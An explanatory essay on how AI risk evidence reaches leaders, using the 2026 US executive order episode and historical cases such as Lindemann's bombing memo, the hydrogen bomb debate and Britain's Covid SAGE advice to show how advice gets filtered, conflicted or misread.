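# Personal advisers and science councils in frontier AI policy

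## How technical advice reaches a head of government

Presidents and prime ministers usually make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) without reading the underlying test results and research papers. They rely on accounts of that evidence from aides, appointed coordinators, chief scientists, councils of outside experts, government testers and AI company executives. Leaders have depended on such intermediaries since at least the atomic bomb. The dependence is more awkward with AI because much of the knowledge is held by a few companies that the resulting policy would bind.

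On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's coordinator for AI and cryptocurrency, had called Trump that morning. Around the same time, Trump spoke with Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump signed a revised order twelve days later.

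### Frontier models and claims about their risks

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data. Engineers do not write those abilities line by line, so even the people who built a model have to test it to find out what it can do. They give it tasks and count how many it completes successfully. A fixed set of such tasks is called a benchmark. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level at a given time, so the term comes to refer to newer models as they are developed.

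The May order grew out of one of these models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model for fear that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. Officials then needed a way to decide which future models deserved the same caution. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the signed order has the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which few people can inspect. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". One of those agency heads, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

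A leader hears about such a model through technical risk claims, which are statements about what the system can do, how likely a harm is, or how strong the evidence is. In an invented example, a testing team reports that a model can break into a hospital's records system without human help and succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. The team adds that nobody was defending the test system, so the success rate against a real hospital could be lower. This claim includes a capability (the break-in), a probability (30%) and a caveat (no defenders).

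The 30% success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 attempts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. It is also a rate per attempt. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. At the bottom of the interval, it would still be about 72%. One aide could therefore truthfully tell a president that the model fails more often than it succeeds, while another could truthfully say that a patient attacker would almost certainly get in, at least on the test system. If either aide left out the caveat, the president could not tell that both claims came from the same 20 trials.

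### The routes to the leader

A personal adviser advises the head of government directly, but only for as long as the leader trusts them. That trust matters more than the adviser's office. Trump took Sacks's May call about two months after Sacks had left the coordinator's job. Chiefs of staff can be personal advisers too. Trump called Stephen Miller "one of my most trusted advisors" when he made him chief of staff, effective 9 November 2026 (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*).

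A "czar" is an informal title for someone a leader appoints to coordinate policy on one subject across government. Most czars have little legal power and have to work through departments that answer to somebody else. Sacks fitted this pattern, but Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of a new AI task force in October 2026, fits it less well because he was already director of national intelligence and kept that office's powers. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of Clayton as "effectively" the AI czar, with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force reports to the president and the chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology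 officer.

A chief scientific adviser holds a permanent official post and supplies evidence to ministers. In Britain, the adviser is a scientist with a staff of civil servants. The nearest American equivalent, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is a political appointee and usually leaves with the president.

Science councils bring in advisers from outside government. The US version is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which Trump re-established in January 2025. It has at most 24 members, all but two of them from outside the federal government. Members serve without pay, and the Department of Energy provides funding and administrative support (Holland & Knight, 2025). The council lapses after two years unless the president extends it (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). Trump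 did not name the first members until March 2026, when ten months of the two years remained.

An assessment panel of scientists has the narrower job of reviewing the evidence on a question and publishing its findings, usually without recommending a policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the familiar example. Such panels reach leaders mainly through their reports and through officials who use those reports in briefings.

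Evaluation institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, produce their own evidence. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration renamed it in 2026 to fit Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes evaluations before release as part of the arrangement.

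Company leaders don't need an official post to advise the president. They can call the president directly, or call someone who sees the president daily. In June 2026, Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

The table gives usual practice for each route; individuals depart from it.

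| Route | Who appoints | Time with the leader | Staff | Published advice | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal adviser | The leader, often informally | Frequent | Few or none | Almost none | Government ethics rules only if the adviser holds a post |
| Czar | The leader | Frequent while in favour | Small team, plus help from departments | Little | Ethics rules, sometimes the looser part-time version |
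| Chief scientific adviser | The government | Occasional, more in a crisis | Permanent office | Some | Civil-service rules |
| Science council | The leader | A few meetings a year at most | Small secretariat | Most reports | Part-time ethics rules; law on advisory committees |
| Assessment panel | Governments or scientific bodies | Little or none | Secretariat | Nearly all | Members declare their interests |
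| Evaluation institute | A minister or department | Little; works through officials | Technical specialists | Varies by country and year | Civil-service rules |
| Company leaders | Nobody | Whenever the leader takes the call | The whole company | None | No government ethics rules; lobbying law may apply |

The advisers who see the leader most often publish the least, and their advice is the hardest for outsiders to check. This is partly for a practical reason, since a president who expects to read a conversation in the newspaper will have fewer frank conversations. But it also means that a wrong number given in a phone call, which hostile readers might have caught in a published assessment, reaches only one listener, who is usually not equipped to question it.

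The "part-time" rules in the table cover special government employees, US officials who are appointed to serve no more than 130 days in a year and may keep outside work under looser ethics rules. One example, according to reporting on the White House Correspondents' Association (2026) site, is Ory Rinat, a senior digital adviser to Trump whose career includes consulting for corporate and political clients. Government auditors counted an average of about 2,000 such employees a year between 2005 and 2014, excluding those on federal boards.

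### Conflicts of interest, expertise gaps and filtering

Three things can go wrong on any of these routes, and they make one another worse.

A conflict of interest is a financial or professional stake that could affect, or appear to affect, the advice a person gives. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, so a government review before release would apply to their own products. It would also apply to OpenAI's products, and Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, so knowing that someone has a stake is not enough to predict their position.

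An adviser's conflict of interest does not make the advice wrong. Sacks reportedly warned that a "voluntary" review could become a licensing system in all but name. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the order signed, concede that voluntary schemes can become templates for compulsory ones. Within a month of the call, something like licensing had arrived, though through export controls that the Commerce Secretary imposed on Anthropic rather than through the review. But a leader has to discount a conflicted adviser's advice and has no good way of knowing by how much.

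The expertise gap is the difference between the technical knowledge a decision needs and what the leader and the advisers have. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), an industry source asked what "substantive expertise" the Treasury had in software vulnerabilities, since the draft order gave it a leading role in finding and fixing them. Specialists were scarce elsewhere too. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the budget of CAISI, the US AI safety centre, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.

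Filtering means selecting, shortening or rewording a claim as it passes from the people who produced it to the leader. Some filtering is necessary, because no president can read every test report. It does damage when people pass on a conclusion without the doubts that came with it, which organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption. In the hospital example, the fact that the test system was undefended drops out this way, without anyone having to lie.

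When Trump heard Sacks's objection to the May draft, he may not have heard that the draft already addressed it. The drafters had foreseen the objection and included a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein's account does not make clear whether Trump heard about this clause.

Publishing evaluations is one defence against filtering, because it lets outsiders compare what a leader says with what the testers found. US officials weakened that defence in 2026 when they told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. According to Gizmodo, they included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible", citing its public findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had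 still not resumed publishing by November.

### How to tell whether advice changed anything

An outsider can compare the leader's position and the policy text before and after the advice, then look for other pressures in the same direction. This can't show for certain what would have happened on 21 May without the phone calls.

A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", which suggests that the callers had little persuading to do. But the White House had sent out the invitations only the day before, so Trump was apparently still willing to sign as late as Wednesday. His overnight change of mind is decent evidence that something in between influenced him. Reports disagree about whether all the calls came early enough to have done so. Axios places all three between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but another press account puts Musk's and Zuckerberg's on Thursday afternoon,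 after Trump had announced the cancellation. If that is right, the two executives may have hardened the decision but cannot have caused it, and more of the responsibility falls to Sacks.

The draft executive order reportedly allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, while the signed order allows up to 30. Participation was voluntary in both. The draft included a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, and McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists an AI-cybersecurity clearinghouse among the signed provisions. The shorter review period bears on one of Sacks's reported complaints, that review would slow American developers down.

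Workload could also explain the shorter review window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed to a recent three-month span with six model releases. At that rate, a 90-day review of every model would keep about six under examination at any moment, and a 30-day review about two. A $10 million testing centre cannot handle six frontier models at once, so an official could have shortened the window for that reason alone, without knowing about the phone calls.

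Trump also faced other pressures. Semafor reported that officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were sympathetic to the callers. Trump's public reason was competition with China. Bessent, OpenAI, and a group of more than 60 Trump-aligned figures, including Steve Bannon, pushed in the other direction. The group had asked for mandatory testing days earlier. The calls probably delayed the order by twelve days and may have helped to shorten the review period, but they did not stop the order or set the direction of policy for long. Semafor also reported that the White House asked OpenAI before the end of June to limit its next model to users the government approved.

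That sequence fits poorly with Frazier and Rozenshtein's conclusion, published a week before the signing, that American AI policy was "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last". This may be true on a given day, but over a month other influences also reached the president.

There are also more general reasons why closeness to a leader is poor evidence of influence. Leaders tend to choose advisers who already agree with them, so policy can match an adviser's opinions without the adviser having changed anything. Press accounts of who "won" a policy dispute often come from people who took part in it. An institution that moves closer to a leader can also lose the independence that made its advice worth having. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to bring three senior CAISI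 officials into the White House. Some observers expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who is close to a head of government. Axios wrote in June 2026 that Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, had not typically been involved in day-to-day AI policy. Later that year, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months, a period that includes June.

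## Science advisers before AI, 1939–2021

This section covers six cases, from the atomic bomb to Covid-19. Governments have released many of the letters, minutes and test results, so anyone can compare what an adviser said with what the leader did next. Nobody outside the White House can yet check what Trump heard on the phone in May 2026. In the six cases, access, interest, expertise and wording all contributed to what went wrong, and the main cause was often not the one the losing side blamed.

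### The Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939–1941

In January 1939 chemists in Berlin published the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that a chain of such splittings could power a bomb, and feared that Germany would build one first. He consulted two other Hungarian physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, and wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign.

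The letter, dated 2 August 1939, described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as almost certain in the near future and a bomb as conceivable but much less certain. It added that a bomb carried into a port by boat could destroy the port, but that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft.

Alexander Sachs, an economist and banker who knew Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. He read out his own summary, which put electric power and medical uses ahead of bombs. Roosevelt understood the point anyway and told an aide to act. Ten days later an Advisory Committee on Uranium met under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It gave $6,000 for experiments, but little else happened for almost two years.

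The push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need only a small sphere of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily, so an aircraft could carry it. The MAUD Committee, a British working group, took up the research. In July 1941 it reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Briggs locked his copy of the report in a safe. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Birmingham in August, he found that Briggs's committee had not seen it.

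Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the government's wartime research office and reported directly to Roosevelt. On 9 October 1941 he took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to press ahead.

Sachs had good access, so lack of access does not explain the lost time. Briggs's committee had too few people who could do the calculation, and the letter gave them little to act on. The MAUD report later estimated the bomb's weight, its explosive force and the year it could be ready. Nobody had those numbers in the autumn of 1939, so a cautious official could reasonably spend $6,000 on a speculative idea and wait, but it is harder to defend Briggs for leaving the MAUD report in a safe.

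Szilard had patented the chain reaction and wanted money for experiments, but his fear of Hitler is enough to explain the letter. That fear turned out to be mistaken. In the New York Review of Books (1982), McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, described Roosevelt's go-ahead to Bush as "a lonely decision spurred by false fear" of what Hitler was doing.

### Lindemann and the bombing of German houses, 1942

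Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who became Lord Cherwell, had been Winston Churchill's friend for almost twenty years when he became the prime minister's main scientific adviser during the Second World War. On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a short memorandum, mostly arithmetic, on what British bombers could do to Germany.

Lindemann estimated from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other English towns that one ton of bombs on a built-up area drove 100 to 200 people from their homes. A bomber would fly about 14 missions in its lifetime and drop three tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in all, making 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Factories would produce about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their total load fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, that would be 200,000 tons, enough on these figures to make 20 to 40 million people homeless in towns with a combined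 population of 22 million. He added that losing a home seemed to hurt morale more than losing a friend or relative, and that there was "little doubt" such bombing would break the people's spirit.

Henry Tizard, who had led the committee behind Britain's radar defences, thought the estimate of destroyed housing was five times too high. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who analysed operations for the Admiralty, independently concluded that it was six times too high. Tizard also doubted that the factories would deliver so many bombers on time, or that crews would find the towns.

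Lindemann had reason to know about the second problem, because in 1941 he had assigned a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, to compare 633 target photographs with what the crews had reported. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. The raids on Hull and Birmingham also did not support his conclusion about morale. Solly Zuckerman and Desmond Bernal, who ran the study of the two cities, completed their report about a week after the memorandum and found no evidence of panic in either city.

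The Allies dropped several times the tonnage Lindemann had used in his calculation. American investigators who surveyed Germany in 1945 estimated that about 7.5 million people were homeless. They found that morale had fallen but that people kept working as long as they had the means.

The quarrel is famous because C. P. Snow, a novelist and former physicist, recounted it in lectures at Harvard in 1960 and in the book *Science and Government*. According to Snow, the post-war survey showed that Lindemann had been wrong by a factor of ten. Snow called influence exercised through one powerful man "court politics", and thought Lindemann's hold on Churchill was the purest example. He warned that a lone scientist among non-scientists is dangerous, whoever the scientist is, because nobody else can catch a mistake.

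Snow's critics, including Lindemann's biographer Lord Birkenhead and the wartime intelligence scientist R. V. Jones, found the portrait unfair, and there is some support for their view in the dates. Lindemann did not start the policy of bombing whole city areas, which the Air Ministry had ordered on 14 February 1942, six weeks before his memorandum. He supplied a numerical estimate to support it, at a time when the navy wanted long-range aircraft to hunt submarines. Tizard also made mistakes. In June 1940 he doubted that the Germans were guiding bombers to England by radio beam, and Jones proved that they were.

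The advice itself was also defensible. Britain had few other ways to attack Germany in early 1942, and the bombing later drew guns and fighters away from the eastern front. Even a fifth of the forecast damage would have been enormous. But Churchill was deciding how to divide scarce aircraft, so it mattered a good deal whether bombing would do all of the forecast damage or only a fifth. Whitehall had plenty of experts, but Tizard and Blackett, who could write to ministers and to Lindemann, lacked Lindemann's daily access to Churchill. The advice Churchill received expressed "little doubt", although it rested on a string of hopeful assumptions.

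### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, a financier on the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed to his colleagues that America respond with "the Super". In this hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The commission asked its science council, the General Advisory Committee, about the proposal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee, and its members included Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi.

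The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. More deuterium would always make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what a ship or aircraft could carry. No member would endorse a high-priority programme to build it.

The report was less clear about how firmly to refuse. All eight members present agreed in the main text that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex stating that a super bomb "should never be produced". Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex that proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge against the weapon. The difference between the main text and the majority annex later hurt Oppenheimer. At his 1954 security hearing, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*,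 a lawyer asked whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer replied. "It opposed the program."

Some critics later suspected that the committee had understated the technical prospects to support a moral objection. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, rejected this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He argued that the forecast could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew in 1949.

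The commissioners split three to two against development. On 9 November they sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), with a covering letter signed by their chairman, David Lilienthal. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, told Truman that he was "keenly aware" of his "lack of special competence" in judging such questions.

The estimated time to build the bomb grew shorter as the forecast passed from the committee to the commissioners and then to Strauss. The committee had given better than even odds of success within five years. The commissioners kept the odds but gave a "probable minimum" of three years. Strauss's own *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) also kept the odds but put the time at "perhaps of the order of two years". These figures do not strictly contradict one another, since five years was a likely date, three a minimum, and two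 a guess at the fastest pace. But a president who read only Strauss would have thought the bomb much nearer. Strauss also corrected the commissioners' warning that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, a claim that had helped the other side. He reported that later studies put the number at many hundreds.

The bomb's supporters had much better access to the president. Strauss talked to an old friend, Sidney Souers, Truman's senior aide on national security, and heard back that Truman wanted the matter brought forward. Teller, by now the weapon's best-known scientific advocate, lobbied in Washington with the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. According to Time's *A Matter of Energy*, McMahon had tracked Strauss down to a hotel cottage in Beverly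 Hills to tell him he was right. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, passed one of their papers straight to Truman.

Oppenheimer's committee kept its advice secret, as the commission had asked. Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side.

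Truman had asked Johnson, Lilienthal and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, for a joint recommendation, but by 19 January 1950 the Chiefs had already persuaded him. The three men met with him for seven minutes on 31 January. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." In Bundy's account, Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

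Bundy thought Truman made the right decision on the evidence before him, but complained that nobody had offered a third course. This course, which Bundy derived from the Fermi–Rabi annex, was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. It needed no inspectors, because each country could detect the other's explosions from outside. The AEC's memorandum supports his complaint in a slightly different way. It listed among its technical premises the belief that the United States could detect a first Soviet test, and later mentioned in one sentence that two advisers would renounce the weapon only if the Russians did the same. The annex that joined these points was in an appendix, so Truman had every part of the idea, but no one had put the parts together for him.

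Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Teller had spent years on the theory of the Super. Oppenheimer's committee wanted more atomic bombs for battlefield use, which would compete with the Super for reactors and staff.

The winners had a strong political case. Gordon Dean, the other commissioner in favour, argued that a public renunciation could give Moscow a monopoly. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote decades later that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. The losers had the stronger technical case. The design Teller was promoting in 1949 did not work, and he and Stanislaw Ulam did not find one that did until 1951. York compared the two countries' tests and concluded that America could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up in time. Bundy accepted York's technical conclusion but thought no president could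 have survived politically after waiting that long.

The losing advisers had expertise but lacked people to take their argument to Truman. Because the annex used the word "never," Truman could only accept or refuse its recommendation.

### Eisenhower's science committee, 1957–1973

Strauss became chairman of the AEC under President Dwight Eisenhower, and for several years he strongly influenced which scientists the president met. In June 1957, when Eisenhower was considering a ban on nuclear tests, Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to meet him. They told Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce bombs with almost no radioactive fallout.

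In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Within weeks Eisenhower moved an obscure group of scientific advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), and appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. According to *Advice and Dissent* (1974), by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, several hundred scientists served on PSAC's panels, and their main job was to give the president and his budget office a check on the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies.

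In the spring of 1958 PSAC gave Eisenhower a second opinion on the test ban, advising him that it would favour the United States, which was ahead. That summer experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to 5 kilotons. New data from underground tests in Nevada then showed that the same network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons, and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion several hundredfold. For underground tests, these findings supported the argument Teller's camp had made all along that the Russians could cheat.

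The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing from late 1958 until 1961, and the treaty of 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. Eisenhower considered the failure to get a complete ban one of the greatest failures of his presidency. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had persuaded him that a ban was desirable, but it could not provide a way to police one.

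Under President Richard Nixon, the committee ran into trouble over loyalty. In 1969 Nixon asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system to shoot down incoming missiles, and several current and former science advisers publicly opposed it. The supersonic airliner caused a second quarrel. *Advice and Dissent* traces that project to the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the air force, which feared that an Anglo-French or Soviet airliner would take the market and damage American prestige.

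Richard Garwin, a physicist on PSAC, led a review of the airliner at Nixon's request. His panel recommended that the government withdraw its support, and the White House kept the report secret. Nixon's science adviser was Lee DuBridge, who had signed the annex against the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier. When Congressman Henry Reuss asked about the report, DuBridge replied in April 1970 that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel concluded in *Advice and Dissent* that DuBridge had meant to deceive Reuss. Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner, using only public information. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and the White House released the report that August, after a lawsuit.

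Nixon abolished the committee in early 1973 and gave some of the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, the head of the National Science Foundation. Stever later wrote that the public dissent over Safeguard and the airliner was certainly an immediate reason for abolishing the committee (*In War and Peace*, 2002).

Nixon had reason to complain that people he consulted in private were opposing his programmes in public. A panel of past and present science advisers discussed the same problem in Boston in the 1980s. As The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* summarised it, the advice has to stay confidential to be useful, but the advisers' authority rests on public trust in their expertise. Defenders of the Safeguard anti-missile system could also argue that it gave Nixon something to trade in the missile treaty of 1972.

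Garwin answered that he served part-time, remained a citizen, and had disclosed nothing confidential. The dissenters' arguments have held up well. Congress voted to shut Safeguard down almost as soon as it began full operation in 1975, and Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, never came close to repaying its cost. In this case the advisers had both the knowledge and the access. The agencies and firms promoting the projects were the ones with a stake in them, and DuBridge's letter shows how a scientist's wording can change when he has to defend his employer's policy.

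In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give it scientific advice of its own. The office produced about 750 studies, which set out policy options without choosing among them. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995, saving about $20 million a year. Supporters of the closure said the office was slow and duplicated the work of other bodies, and some conservatives still resented its scepticism about missile defence in space.

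### The X-ray laser, 1983–1988

President Ronald Reagan announced that missile defence programme on 23 March 1983, hoping to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". One candidate was the X-ray laser, which would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams aimed at Soviet missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed the laser. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Teller had co-founded, was developing the laser, and Teller was its chief promoter.

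How much Teller influenced the speech is unclear. A former Livermore physicist, writing on The Days Forward, remembers that Teller decided to tell Reagan about a successful laser test and that the speech followed a few days later. But historians date Teller's White House meeting to September 1982, six months before the speech, and tend to give more weight to a February 1983 meeting at which the Joint Chiefs told Reagan that missile defence deserved another look. Reagan had also long disliked relying on the threat of retaliation.

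Teller's later claims are much better documented. Roy Woodruff, who oversaw the laser work at Livermore, complained that Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, had given officials "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" information, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), then reviewed the letters in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

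In December 1983 Teller told Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", meaning a looser match with the predictions, and to add that the laser was not ready for engineering. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

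A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, about a more powerful version called Super-Excalibur. He wrote that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theory, and nobody had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted a reply telling Nitze that the chance of ever building such a weapon was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He added that even the original, weaker version would not reach its goal that century at current funding, though about $150 million a year would bring it much closer. Batzel again asked him not to send the letter, partly because it requested money outside the normal channel.

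Woodruff met with Nitze for two hours in February 1985 but left nothing in writing. He never reached the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, who had received a similar letter from Teller. He also could not get a meeting with CIA director William Casey, whom Wood briefed that April. Wood's briefing relied on test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong.

The GAO's findings weaken Woodruff's case. Just over two weeks after drafting his first correction, he sent Keyworth a memorandum that described two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory's official briefings, including his, contained claims similar to most of those he objected to. Livermore scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate, and the officials who had received the statements told a government investigator that they did not feel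 misled.

The auditors did not judge whether either side's physics was right, though. They used the laboratory's official statements as their standard, but the laboratory depended on the programme for money, so it had reason to be optimistic in those too. They also did not look for official statements about the desk-sized weapon, the most dramatic claim. When asked in Congress in 1986 for data to support that claim, Batzel said there were none. Congressman Pete Stark led an attempt to have the report withdrawn, but the auditors refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

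Outside physicists had less at stake. In April 1987 an American Physical Society panel with access to secret data reported on lasers and particle beams as weapons. It judged that the country would need at least ten more years of research just to know whether they could work against missiles, and that many of the basic physical ideas behind the X-ray laser still needed proof. Teller complained that the society had refused to publish replies from scientists in the programme alongside the report. Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had co-chaired the panel, addressed that charge in *Letters* in The Scientist. A Livermore study was equally discouraging about guns in orbit, a different part of the plan, as Fred Kaplan reported in the Boston Globe in *Space guns will not shield US from missiles, defense lab says*.

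Energy Secretary John Herrington responded to the quarrel during a visit to the laboratory. He said that Woodruff's criticism had hurt the project and cautioned weapons scientists against disagreeing in public, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

The United States never fielded Teller's laser, though some credit the programme with pressing Moscow to negotiate. Teller's defenders can also say that his letters were full of qualifiers such as "in principle" and "considerable luck", that he wrote as an individual, and that the United States needed to know whether the Soviet Union could build such a laser. But most of the harm came from the wording of the letters. Nitze and McFarlane had no training in physics, so the qualifiers meant less to them than to a physicist like Keyworth, and a desk-sized laser that stops every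 missile is easier to remember than "in principle". None of the three received the written correction, because its author lacked Teller's access to them.

### Covid-19 in Britain, 2020–2021

In 2020, Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, saw Prime Minister Boris Johnson constantly. They chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brought in outside experts and summed up their views for ministers.

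In mid-March 2020 SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every five to six days. On 23 March it put the doubling time for patients in intensive care at three to four days. An epidemic that doubles every five and a half days grows about 2.4-fold in a week, while one that doubles every three and a half days grows fourfold. Because of the error, ministers greatly underestimated the harm done by each day of waiting. The advisers had also thought that measures short of a lockdown could be adjusted to keep the wave of infection manageable. According to the BBC, Vallance later told the public inquiry into the pandemic that they had been "wrong" about this.

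Johnson had trouble with such numbers even when they were right. Vallance kept private notes in the evenings, and the inquiry heard extracts from them in November 2023. In May 2020 he wrote that the prime minister was "clearly bamboozled" by the modelling on schools, and in another entry that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". If a treatment cuts deaths from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, the risk falls by half in relative terms but by only 0.1 percentage points in absolute terms.

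Vallance told the inquiry that Johnson had given up science at 15, but that other leaders had similar difficulties. When a European counterpart said on a call that his leader struggled with exponential curves, all the other advisers laughed because theirs did too. Vallance's notes are also one exhausted official's impressions, and he said he had never meant to publish them.

SAGE supplied estimates, and someone still had to weigh deaths against closed schools and lost work. But ministers described their policy as "following the science", which implied that the evidence pointed to one course of action. SAGE encouraged this impression by reporting a consensus. Snow had worried about a single scientist at the prime minister's side. Johnson had dozens of scientists advising him through SAGE, but he heard one agreed view rather than the disagreements in their meetings.

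Vallance testified that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, tended to make enthusiastic claims before he had evidence for them and then had to retreat within days, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The Covid inquiry found that the Treasury's scheme to subsidise restaurant meals in August 2020 was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice", the BBC reported.

Money played a smaller part than in the weapons cases, though newspapers reported in September 2020 that Vallance held about £600,000 of shares in GSK, a drug company working on a vaccine. The government said he took no part in commercial decisions about vaccines.

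That same month SAGE advised ministers to consider a short lockdown, and Johnson decided against it. He had just heard from scientists with a range of views, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford, who opposed a national lockdown. Snow had recommended something like this, with leaders listening to experts who disagree, but it does not help much if the leader cannot judge between them. Johnson announced a second national lockdown on 31 October.

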